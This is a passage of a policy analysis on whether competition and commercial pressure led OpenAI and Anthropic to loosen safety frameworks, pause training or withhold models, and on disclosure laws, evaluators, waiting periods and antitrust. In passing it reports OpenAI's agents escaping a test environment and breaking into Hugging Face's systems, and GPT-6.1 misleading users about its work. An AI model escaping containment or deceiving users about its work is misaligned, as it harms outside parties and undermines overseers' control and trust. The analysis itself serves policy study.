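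### The size of OpenAI's "real competitive cost"

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that pausing had a "real competitive cost". *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the pause covered both training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. The statement is direct evidence that the company's leaders believe in a launch penalty, or at least want others to. They were arguing for standards that would apply to every lab, and that argument is stronger if a lab that pauses alone loses ground to competitors.

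No published figure shows how far the pauses set OpenAI back. Its two training pauses lasted about six weeks in total, as long as the Anthropic delay that Amodei called "very substantial" when it was announced. But in August OpenAI kept smaller runs going and held its largest one back for longer, so the total is only a rough guide to the setback.

Jackson wrote that users responded to the GPT-6.1 decision by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. This is the clearest sign in any of these cases that customers wanted to punish a delay, but angry posts are easy to write, and Jackson gave no evidence that the users followed through.

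Revenue figures give only a very rough idea of what withholding GPT-6.1 cost OpenAI. The company's fourth-quarter revenue, which disappointed investors on 4 December, was running about $12 billion a year below target. GPT-6.1 would have gone on sale near the start of that quarter, so the hold may have caused some of the shortfall. However, press reports blamed the muted response to GPT-6.2, and the hold could account for anywhere from none to most of the gap.

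Billing data could help show whether GPT-6.1's absence led businesses to move spending from OpenAI to Anthropic in October. GPT-6.1's main improvement was in long tasks, so a larger shift among businesses that relied on OpenAI for long, unsupervised tasks than among those that mainly used it for short questions would suggest that the model's absence was a cause.

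## Whether labs changed their safety rules in response

Labs publish their safety frameworks with dates and lists of changes, so loosened rules are easier to document than lost customers. If lost business made labs less careful, we would expect them to loosen their rules soon after a cautious launch that lost them money. OpenAI loosened part of its framework in April 2025 and Anthropic did so in February 2026, but neither is known to have lost money on a cautious launch shortly before. Both labs became more cautious in the second half of 2026.

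| Date | Lab | Before | After | Reason the lab gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Release only if risk after safeguards is medium or lower | Release dangerous abilities with strong safeguards, and possibly weaker ones if a rival is careless | A careless rival limits what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Pause if safeguards can't keep risk acceptable | Promise a delay only with a clear lead or careful rivals | A lone pause would let the least careful labs set the pace |
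| August 2026 | OpenAI | Monitor mainly the riskiest training runs and internal uses | Monitor far more training and testing, and stop if in doubt | A break-in by its AI agents, and Astra's hacking ability |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Outside review of some risk reports | Outside evaluators with access like an employee's | Faster AI progress, and the same break-in |

### A "painful" week

In mid-February 2025, days before Anthropic was due to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. According to a profile in Bloomberg Businessweek, the company's testers offered to finish their extra checks in 72 hours without sleep. Amodei told them, "If you do that, you will not do a good job," and gave them more time. After almost a week they concluded the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released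 it a little late.

Amodei called the delay "painful", given the competition. He was presumably worried that rivals would pull ahead, or that the delay would unsettle investors before Anthropic closed an investment round valuing it at more than $60 billion. Lost sales can't have been the main reason. Anthropic's older models stayed on sale during the delay, and even a full week's revenue, about $38 million at April's rate of $2 billion a year, was less than 0.1% of the company's value.

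The delay did not make Anthropic less careful in the months that followed. In May 2025 it switched on stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, which included classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The episode may still have made its leaders warier of promising long delays. Amodei told Bloomberg Businessweek that "you can't really fight the market head-on", and a year later Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

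### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it gave safety testers (Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025)). Testers had six months for GPT-4 and only days for the newer o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said the tests were less thorough and had too few resources, and sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One tester called the approach "reckless" (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*).

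Better tools could explain part of the cut. Four days after the report, OpenAI wrote in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it had built automated tests to keep up. But to learn in one week what once took six months, testers would have to work about 26 times as fast. Automation may achieve that for known dangers, because the test questions already exist, but it helps less with new dangers, which somebody first has to think of. The complaints about resources also suggest that automation had not made up the whole difference.

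This is the best evidence that a lab narrowed its safety margin under commercial pressure, though it comes from anonymous sources. The pressure OpenAI's staff described came from the speed of other labs, so this is not evidence of a launch penalty. GPT-4 had the longest testing period and was a great commercial success, which gave OpenAI little reason to think that customers punished long tests.

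Safety documents also came late that spring. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 and published its model card, which reports safety tests, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a similar document, saying it was not a frontier model. A late document doesn't prove that the tests were late, and Google had labelled its first version experimental. But outsiders couldn't spot gaps in the tests before people started using the model. A lab that publishes late can also skip a test with less risk of being noticed, which is the kind of hidden saving Stein's model predicts.

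### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, allowed it to release a model only if the risk was medium or lower with safeguards in place. The April 2025 version dropped the low and medium ratings and kept only High and Critical. OpenAI could release a model with High abilities, meaning ones that might make existing routes to severe harm easier, if its safeguards reduced the risk enough. The new rule was not clearly weaker, because the old rating had also taken safeguards into account.

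The more controversial change was a clause about competitors. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another lab released a system with High or Critical abilities and without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened. It also promised to lower its safeguards only if:

- the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
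- it publicly acknowledged the change
- its safeguards remained more protective than the other lab's

The reasoning is that strong safeguards at one lab achieve less when another lab offers the same dangerous help. If a rival's filter misses 60% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's misses 5%, an attacker who can use either model will choose the rival's. Letting OpenAI's filter miss 30% would hardly help that attacker, but someone who only uses ChatGPT would get through six times as often. The effect on overall risk therefore depends on how easily dangerous users switch between models, and OpenAI would make that estimate itself.

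The third condition is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI could lower its safeguards almost to the level of a careless rival's and still be the more protective of the two. If every lab had this clause, none could be the first to use it. But if one lab without such a rule lowered its safeguards, the others could follow. Only the condition on overall risk would stop them.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and others. It also reported objections to a separate change that made testing for the spread of disinformation voluntary.

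The Decoder noted that the new framework came shortly after the reports of shorter testing. OpenAI must have started drafting it earlier, so the reports are unlikely to have prompted it. OpenAI may have borrowed the clause from Anthropic, which had adopted a similar one in October 2024. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any use of the clause, so the change may have had no effect on its safeguards so far.

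### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic had described its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of this kind, as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards. This implied the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that promise with narrower ones in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The new promises cover only "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

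Anthropic still promises to delay such a model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise applies if even one competitor has such a model and can't make that argument.

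The change was smaller than it looked, because the old promise already had an escape clause. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, in 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, a broader clause let it do so if another developer was about to cross one of Anthropic’s danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

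The 2026 revision mainly changed what happens when Anthropic doesn't know how careful its rivals are. Under the old rule, it could lower its safeguards only if it had reason to believe they were careless, whereas now it has to delay only if it has strong evidence that they are careful or far behind. Labs see little of each other's safety work, so this uncertainty is common.

Anthropic described a collective action problem. If it paused while others continued, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest standards alone. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, it also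 cited "heightened competition".

None of these reasons is a launch penalty. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one lab pauses and the others race ahead, "has not yet arisen". It also wrote that it had introduced its ASL-3 safeguards at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company". These statements are fairly credible, because a lab that wanted to justify a weaker promise would have had good reason to mention any customers or revenue it had lost by being careful.

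Critics suspected simpler motives. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient". In Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Tegmark said that all the labs "succumb to the incentives", and that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

The old rule also had a design flaw. Williams and Freund explain that it gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare a model dangerous, because doing so could have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. A lab might have wanted to remove that incentive even if it did not expect to lose customers.

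### How much protection the promise gave

Anthropic weakened its promises about more powerful models without lowering any safeguard it already had. It turned its commitment to protect those models' weights from theft by foreign states into a recommendation for the whole industry. It had also promised to make a written case for safety once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and it dropped that promise.

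Anthropic had never invoked its promise to pause, and Williams and Freund already thought it unlikely that it ever would. They still believe that dropping the promise makes the release of an unacceptably dangerous model more likely. A lab that admits high risk in a published report and then proceeds will probably attract less scrutiny, and perhaps less regulation, than one that breaks an explicit promise. An actual pause would also have signaled to governments that the danger was serious.

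In return, Anthropic promised to publish a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a risk report that covers some models only its staff can use. These additions made Williams and Freund view the revision more favourably. They note, however, that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports. It must bring in an outside reviewer only if a model is highly capable and the company has removed important information from the public version of the report.

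The revision is therefore only limited evidence for the safety link. It removed a promise that Anthropic might not have kept and added information that the public can only partly check. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, and the July edition still included an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

### Stricter practice in late 2026

Around the time Anthropic withdrew the promise, Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind thought no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. Nine months after the withdrawal, Anthropic slowed down on its own while still waiting for Congress to act, announcing its six-week training delay and moving more than 100 employees to safety work.

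The lab acted more cautiously after it made its written rule less cautious, so the rule is a poor guide to how much care it takes. But a longer delay doesn't prove that its safety margin widened, because its models were by then far more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A six-week delay in 2026 may have left more danger than a one-week delay did in 2025.

OpenAI also became stricter. It paused training twice and withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, which Zeff called a rare case of a major developer dropping a release over safety. It expanded its monitoring of models during development, which had concentrated on frontier training runs and internal uses of its best models. From August, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests in which a model at least as capable as Sol used tools. If an alert suggests that a model has broken through a critical security boundary, staff are expected to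 stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI also said it was rewriting its framework because models were reaching thresholds that were once hypothetical (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

The *Financial Times*, however, reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI preparedness team* that OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the newspaper was right, OpenAI disbanded the team a month before it tightened its safety rules.

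### What made the caution affordable

Incidents are the best-supported explanation. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused some of its research, and in August it attributed its slower pace to the break-in and to evidence of Astra's hacking ability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also cited the break-in as a reason for slowing down, along with AI's growing role in building its successors.

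An incident can change a lab's decision by leading managers to raise their estimate of the danger or to expect more of the blame for the next accident. It may also shrink the launch penalty, because customers and journalists may be more patient with a delay when they have just read about a break-in. OpenAI told reporters that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the incident, and Astra would have triggered stricter rules anyway.

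Public pressure from staff came too late to explain OpenAI's first pause. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September, accusing both labs of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. In *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) also quote OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who doubted that any lab could responsibly continue at full speed for much longer. Warnings from people this senior may well have influenced the decisions that followed in September and November.

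Regulation looks less important. California, New York and the European Union had begun to require labs to publish safety frameworks, but publishing a framework is a much smaller burden than delaying a model. The US government was pushing against delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China would not.

A commercial lead may have made OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 easier. It had launched Astra less than a month earlier, so it could withhold the next version and still sell a very strong product. But it didn't have that advantage in August, when it paused training before Astra went on sale. In November, Anthropic had lost momentum to Astra, but its revenue was running at more than 30 times the rate of April 2025, when Amodei described a delay of about a week as painful. High revenue can let a lab afford a delay even if it isn't ahead.

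Labs may also have found it easier to wait because others were talking about waiting. The Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) described the GPT-6.1 decision as part of a broader industry push to slow down until safety measures caught up.

These conditions overlapped in the autumn of 2026, and only two labs are involved, so nobody can say how much each condition mattered. A year without a serious incident would be a better test. If wealthy labs stopped delaying models once the break-in was no longer in the news, incidents would look like the more important cause.

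### A launch penalty or fear of rivals

A lab can loosen its safety rules even if investors, users and the press haven't penalized it for a cautious release, because it fears that a less careful lab will get ahead. Anthropic's argument for its February revision would hold even if every customer and investor stayed loyal during a pause, because a less careful lab could still build the more powerful model, cause a catastrophe with it, or gain more influence over how the industry develops.

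The two are hard to separate in practice, because a lab that falls behind usually loses customers as well. Those customers may not object to caution and may simply prefer the better model, but the lab sees the same loss of revenue either way.

The wording of the new rules fits fear of rivals better than fear of losing sales. OpenAI's clause depends on what another lab releases, and Anthropic's promises depend on how advanced and how careful its competitors are, but neither depends on the company's own sales. However, a lab worried about sales would be unlikely to say so in a safety policy, because reckless rivals are a more respectable reason than impatient customers. Anthropic's willingness to delay when it is clearly ahead is consistent with both motives, because a leading lab's customers have no better product to switch to.

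The timing of the rule changes is more useful evidence of their cause than their wording. No documented loss of customers, revenue or investment preceded OpenAI's clause, its shorter tests or Anthropic's revision. Among the changes with public records, only the looser filters on Claude Fable 5 followed complaints about a cautious launch, and Anthropic had already planned to loosen them. The documents therefore support the claim that competition weakens safety commitments, but give little support to the narrower claim that labs weaken them because outsiders punished earlier caution.

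The distinction affects which remedies would help. More patient customers would reduce a launch penalty but do little for a lab that fears a reckless competitor. That lab needs to know what its competitors are doing, or to see them bound by the same rules. Amodei's September plan reflects this. He committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators whatever other companies did, but wrote that common limits on the pace of progress would require coordination among companies and, for some measures, government support.

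The *International AI Safety Report* is similarly cautious. Bengio and colleagues write that the pace of AI development can create pressure to put speed ahead of risk management, but they do not estimate how much safety work labs have cut as a result. They also write that there is limited evidence on how well most safeguards and frameworks work in practice. The report came out in early February 2026, three weeks before Anthropic's revision and months before the training pauses, so it could not account for either.

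## Disclosure rules and shared release norms

A cautious lab has less to lose if its rivals have to wait too, or if releasing first is worth less. It also gains if outsiders can tell real caution from marketing or from problems with the product. By December 2026 some disclosure rules had become law, but every scheme for labs to slow down together was still voluntary or only a proposal.

### What the disclosure laws require

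California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company tests for abilities that could cause a catastrophe, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people, and how the results affect its decisions to release a model or use it widely in-house. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The company may leave out trade secrets and details that would weaken security if published.

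New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators first passed a version that would have forbidden labs to release a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Both states therefore require labs to explain their release decisions but do not dictate those decisions.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, including with simulated attacks, and to reduce any serious risks they find. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a code of practice that spells out how to comply, but Meta refused. Before selling a model, signatories send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider its risk acceptable. The code also calls for a "safety margin" to allow for weaknesses in the tests and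 safeguards.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who sees the test results | The public, in summary | The public, in summary | The AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
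| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to keep a model off the market | No | No | Yes |

The American fines are tiny for a company like Anthropic, which earns $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter pace. At that pace, the largest European fine would be about $2 billion. But if a delay lowered Anthropic's market value by 1%, the loss would be about $14 billion, so a lab that cared only about money might prefer to risk the fine. The European Commission's power to keep a model off the market is a bigger threat than the fines.

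### Comparing one lab's caution with another's

These laws don't give customers or investors enough information to compare how careful two labs are. Each lab chooses its own danger thresholds and tests, and decides how to summarise the results. No lab has to publish how many weeks it spent testing, how many harmless requests its filters stop or how many dangerous ones they miss. A lab that tested for six weeks and a lab that tested for three days can both report that they found the risk acceptable. The AI Office can compare labs better because it receives the full reports.

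Decisions not to release a model leave even less of a public record. California requires the public report only when a lab releases a model, so OpenAI didn't have to publish one for GPT-6.1 Astra. Labs do have to send state officials regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, but those aren't public.

SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a lab that invented a catastrophic danger to promote a model would be breaking the law. The ban may not cover statements about the faults OpenAI found in GPT-6.1, such as the model misleading users about its work, because those faults need not threaten a catastrophe. Lawmakers could close the gap by requiring any lab that publicly blames a delay on safety to show its test results to a regulator, who would confirm or deny the explanation without publishing the details.

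California's law also gives labs a reason to promise less. The state enforces whatever a lab has promised in its own framework, so a lab that promises more has more ways to break the law. A lab can weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, but a cautious lawyer would still advise it to promise little in the first place. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by setting a common minimum, so that vague promises no longer protect a lab.

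### When disclosure adds to the penalty

A lab can lose customers by disclosing restrictions that its rivals do not disclose. Claude Fable 5's system card revealed limits on AI research that few users would have noticed, and the disclosure caused a backlash.

Suppose two labs each divert 3% of requests to a weaker model, and a buyer who would pay $100 for a service with no diversion pays $1 less for each percentage point it knows about. If only one lab discloses the diversion, the buyer offers that lab $97 and its rival $100 for the same service. The lab that disclosed can raise its price to $100 again by dropping the restriction, which may reduce safety, or by not disclosing it next time, which makes the product harder to judge.

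In theory, labs shouldn't benefit from hiding how often they divert requests, provided buyers know that every lab diverts some. Those buyers should suspect the worst of any lab that won't publish a figure, so the lab with the lowest rate will publish, the next-lowest will follow, and soon only the lab with the highest rate will have a reason to stay silent. This doesn't work when buyers don't know there is something to ask about, and hardly anyone would have thought to ask Anthropic whether Fable gave deliberately weaker answers to AI researchers.

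If both labs had to report diversions on the same form, the buyer would offer each of them $97 and the candid lab would lose nothing to its rival. The form should use broad categories rather than exact rules, since a precise list of what a filter catches would also help people get around the filter.

### A standard report on filters

When Anthropic loosened Fable's filters, it announced how much less often they triggered but not how many more dangerous requests got through. A lab that reports only false positives gets credit for any loosening, even a reckless one. Reporting only the dangerous requests that get through would be no better, because a lab could get that number to zero by blocking every request.

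A useful standard report would contain:

- the share of harmless requests stopped, from a common set that includes ordinary medical, biological and programming work
- the share of dangerous requests that get through, including after repeated rewording
- what happens to a stopped request, and which model answers it if there is a fallback
- the results for the previous version of the filter on the same requests

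An outside body would have to write the test's dangerous requests and keep them secret, or labs could train their filters on them. It would also need its own definition of danger, since Anthropic's main test covers only what the company's policy defines as harmful.

Good measurements would take a lot of work. Testers would need about 2,300 dangerous requests per filter to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a filter that misses 1% of them from one that misses 2%. Running both filters on the same requests would reduce that number, but experts would still have to write a large set of realistic ones.

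This report would show whether a popular change made the product less safe, which is the largest gap in the evidence on Fable. But it might not reduce the launch penalty. Customers who bear none of the harm when a filter misses a dangerous request could look up the false positives and buy from the lab with the fewest. To keep customers from using the report to find the loosest filters, regulators would also need to limit misses.

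### Evaluators inside the lab

Some precautions don't show up in a test of the finished product. To cover these, Amodei proposed in September that every leading lab host a permanent team of outside evaluators with the same access as employees. The team would check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how the lab trains its models. He called this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

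Evaluators with this access could see whether a lab had delayed a model for safety or because it performed badly, and whether it had quietly cut two weeks of testing. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI ignored employees' security concerns months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Executives had asked for faster testing, and the appropriate security checks did not take place. An embedded evaluator might have reported this to someone outside the company.

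Anthropic agreed in October to have METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In November METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The finding is useful, and a lab might have kept it to itself. But it also publicizes how capable Anthropic's models are, so it doesn't show whether METR could publish something that embarrassed the company.

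In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that such evaluators can stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the lab engineers they work beside earn, they will eventually apply for jobs at the lab. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from the lab's investors. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion".

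Banking offers a partial answer to the question of pay. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which examines America's national banks, gets most of its money from fees on those banks. But the government employs the examiners, and a bank can't dismiss them. A levy on all large AI labs could similarly fund evaluators, and a public body could assign them to labs. Rules could also bar evaluators from taking jobs at labs they had recently examined. None of this solves Gyges's problem while the arrangement is voluntary, because Anthropic can still end it.

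### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

Labs use their newest models to develop the next ones, so a lab that gets a strong model first can move further ahead, which makes being first more valuable. To slow this down, Amodei proposed in his November essay that labs wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on more capable AI. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes him calling the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop".

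The wait restricts only what the lab does with the model internally, so the lab could still sell it to customers from the first day. Subscribers would notice nothing, which makes the wait unusually good at avoiding a launch penalty. The drawback is that the next model arrives late. A rival might also buy access during the wait and use the model for research that the lab has ruled out for itself, unless the terms of sale prevented it.

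Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version, which Häggström (2026) quotes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei described this as an experiment and a first small step, and The Straits Times reports that he may lengthen the wait over time.

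The definitions let Anthropic decide which models advance the frontier, and a series of small improvements might never trigger the wait. Safety research can continue, but much of the software written for safety experiments also helps build stronger models.

Gould and Bostock used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much waiting would delay superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait delays it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. In September, Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If each day of waiting added 2.1 days of delay, labs would have to wait almost six months per model to gain one year. The wait needed is probably longer, since each day of a 60-day wait adds less delay than each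 day of a 14-day wait.

Häggström, who wants labs to stop altogether, found the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would reach dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days, and research would continue throughout.

The difference between 14 days and 60 also bears on whether commercial pressure narrows safety margins. A Reuters report in The Straits Times interprets it as a sign of pressure from investors who want new models. Altman has suggested that he worries about that pressure too, saying OpenAI would put off its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). But fear of rivals could explain Anthropic's short wait just as well. At the rate in Gan's race model, losing 126 days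 alone would cut a lab's chance of winning an evenly matched three-way race from 33% to about 27%, but if all three labs waited, each would keep its 33% chance.

Amodei wants Congress to make waiting periods compulsory. His outline of a federal law also includes risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on the overall pace of development. A legal requirement would impose the same delay on rivals and make an early lead less valuable.

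### Shared thresholds and a testing body

A fixed wait is the same length whether a model is safe or dangerous, but under OpenAI's proposal, any slowdown would depend on test results. OpenAI wants governments to agree on ways to measure how much AI is speeding up AI research, and to set "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". In November 2025 it had made a milder suggestion, that the leading labs themselves agree on safety principles and share their safety research.

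Shared thresholds would put delays where they are most useful, because a lab with good safeguards could continue while a careless one had to stop. The careful lab would then reach the market first, reversing the launch penalty. However, this would depend on reliable measurements. If labs ran their own tests, the lab that tested least thoroughly would find the least danger and would rarely have to stop. OpenAI has not specified where the thresholds should be or what should happen to a lab that ignores them.

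Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites a CNN report that the talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hassabis modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. It can fine or expel brokers, and the threat works because the law requires most brokerages to join. Without a similar law for AI, a lab that failed the body's test could leave and release its model anyway.

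### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document commits the companies to four layers of control, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes at length. Each company must monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, give an internal team the power to check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board receive the reports.

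Deutscher's *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026) notes that top labs already had many of these controls. The outside auditor is the most useful addition, because it could confirm a lab's reasons for a delay. But the four layers don't require a company to publish the auditor's findings or to hold a model back. The companies choose their own auditors. The pact names none and has no legal force, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026).

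Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Duball reports that the government announced no way to enforce it. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can take action against companies that deceive customers by breaking public promises. The signatories plan to meet regularly to write standards, which could eventually give the agreement more substance. Amodei called the agreement only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety.

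| Scheme | What a lab must do | Who checks | If the lab defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial | Wait 14 days before a new frontier model helps build the next | Anthropic, and METR if its access extends that far | Damage to its reputation |
| Amodei's proposed law | Wait 60 to 90 days | Embedded evaluators | Congress would have to decide |
| OpenAI's shared thresholds | Slow or stop when it can't meet a common safety bar | Governments | Unspecified |
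| Industry testing body | Submit models for testing before release | The body | Undecided, and the lab could leave |
| White House Accord | Set up four layers of control | The lab's own team, board committee and chosen auditor | No announced penalty |

A lab that defects from any of these schemes today risks only bad publicity. The Accord does little to reduce the launch penalty because it doesn't make any lab wait, and Anthropic's trial makes only Anthropic wait.

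### When rivals agree to wait

Labs that want to slow down together also have to consider antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, so rivals that agree to delay their products run a much greater legal risk than a lab that delays a model on its own. Delaying alone carries little antitrust risk because it involves no agreement, but it is the hardest form of caution for a lab to afford.

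Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or cutting output, as illegal regardless of the justification. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A pact to release no new models before March looks a lot like a cut in output. An agreement that every model must pass the same safety test is easier to defend, even if it delays some launches.

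Safety alone may not be a sufficient defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Labs would do better to argue that a shared test helps competition because it lets buyers who can't judge safety themselves compare products.

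Antitrust enforcers have reason to be suspicious when an industry agrees to go slowly. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused American car makers of conspiring for years to hold back devices that reduced air pollution. The companies had presented their cooperation as a joint effort to develop the technology. They settled without admitting guilt.

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. Their evidence is largely that Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with Amodei's September essay on the day it appeared. The companies can reply that publicly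 endorsing an idea is not the same as making a deal. The plaintiffs don't object to the labs asking the government for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption.

Successful plaintiffs in such cases can collect three times their losses, so the threat of a lawsuit makes joint caution more expensive. But one complaint by four subscribers doesn't show that customers in general want to punish it.

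### Exemptions and official guidance

Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay, where he asked the government to mediate between the labs or at least issue a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that labs didn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation to begin. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a larger request, in which AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations would let labs compare test results and warn each other about dangers, but not agree on release dates.

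Most of the antitrust specialists consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption. Several thought official guidance would be enough. A group of labs could describe its plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The group could also seek a similar opinion from the FTC. One specialist preferred guidance because agencies can withdraw it more easily than Congress can repeal a law. Another thought a standards organisation could handle safety within the existing rules. The Chamber, a business lobby, published the answers without names or an exact count, so they don't show how common these views are among antitrust specialists.

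In a business review letter, the Justice Department tells labs what it intends to do, but the letter doesn't stop customers from suing. Only Congress could protect the labs completely, by granting an exemption or ordering the delay itself. If a law made every lab wait 60 days, the labs wouldn't need an agreement that they might have to defend in court.

### Self-policing, moats and China

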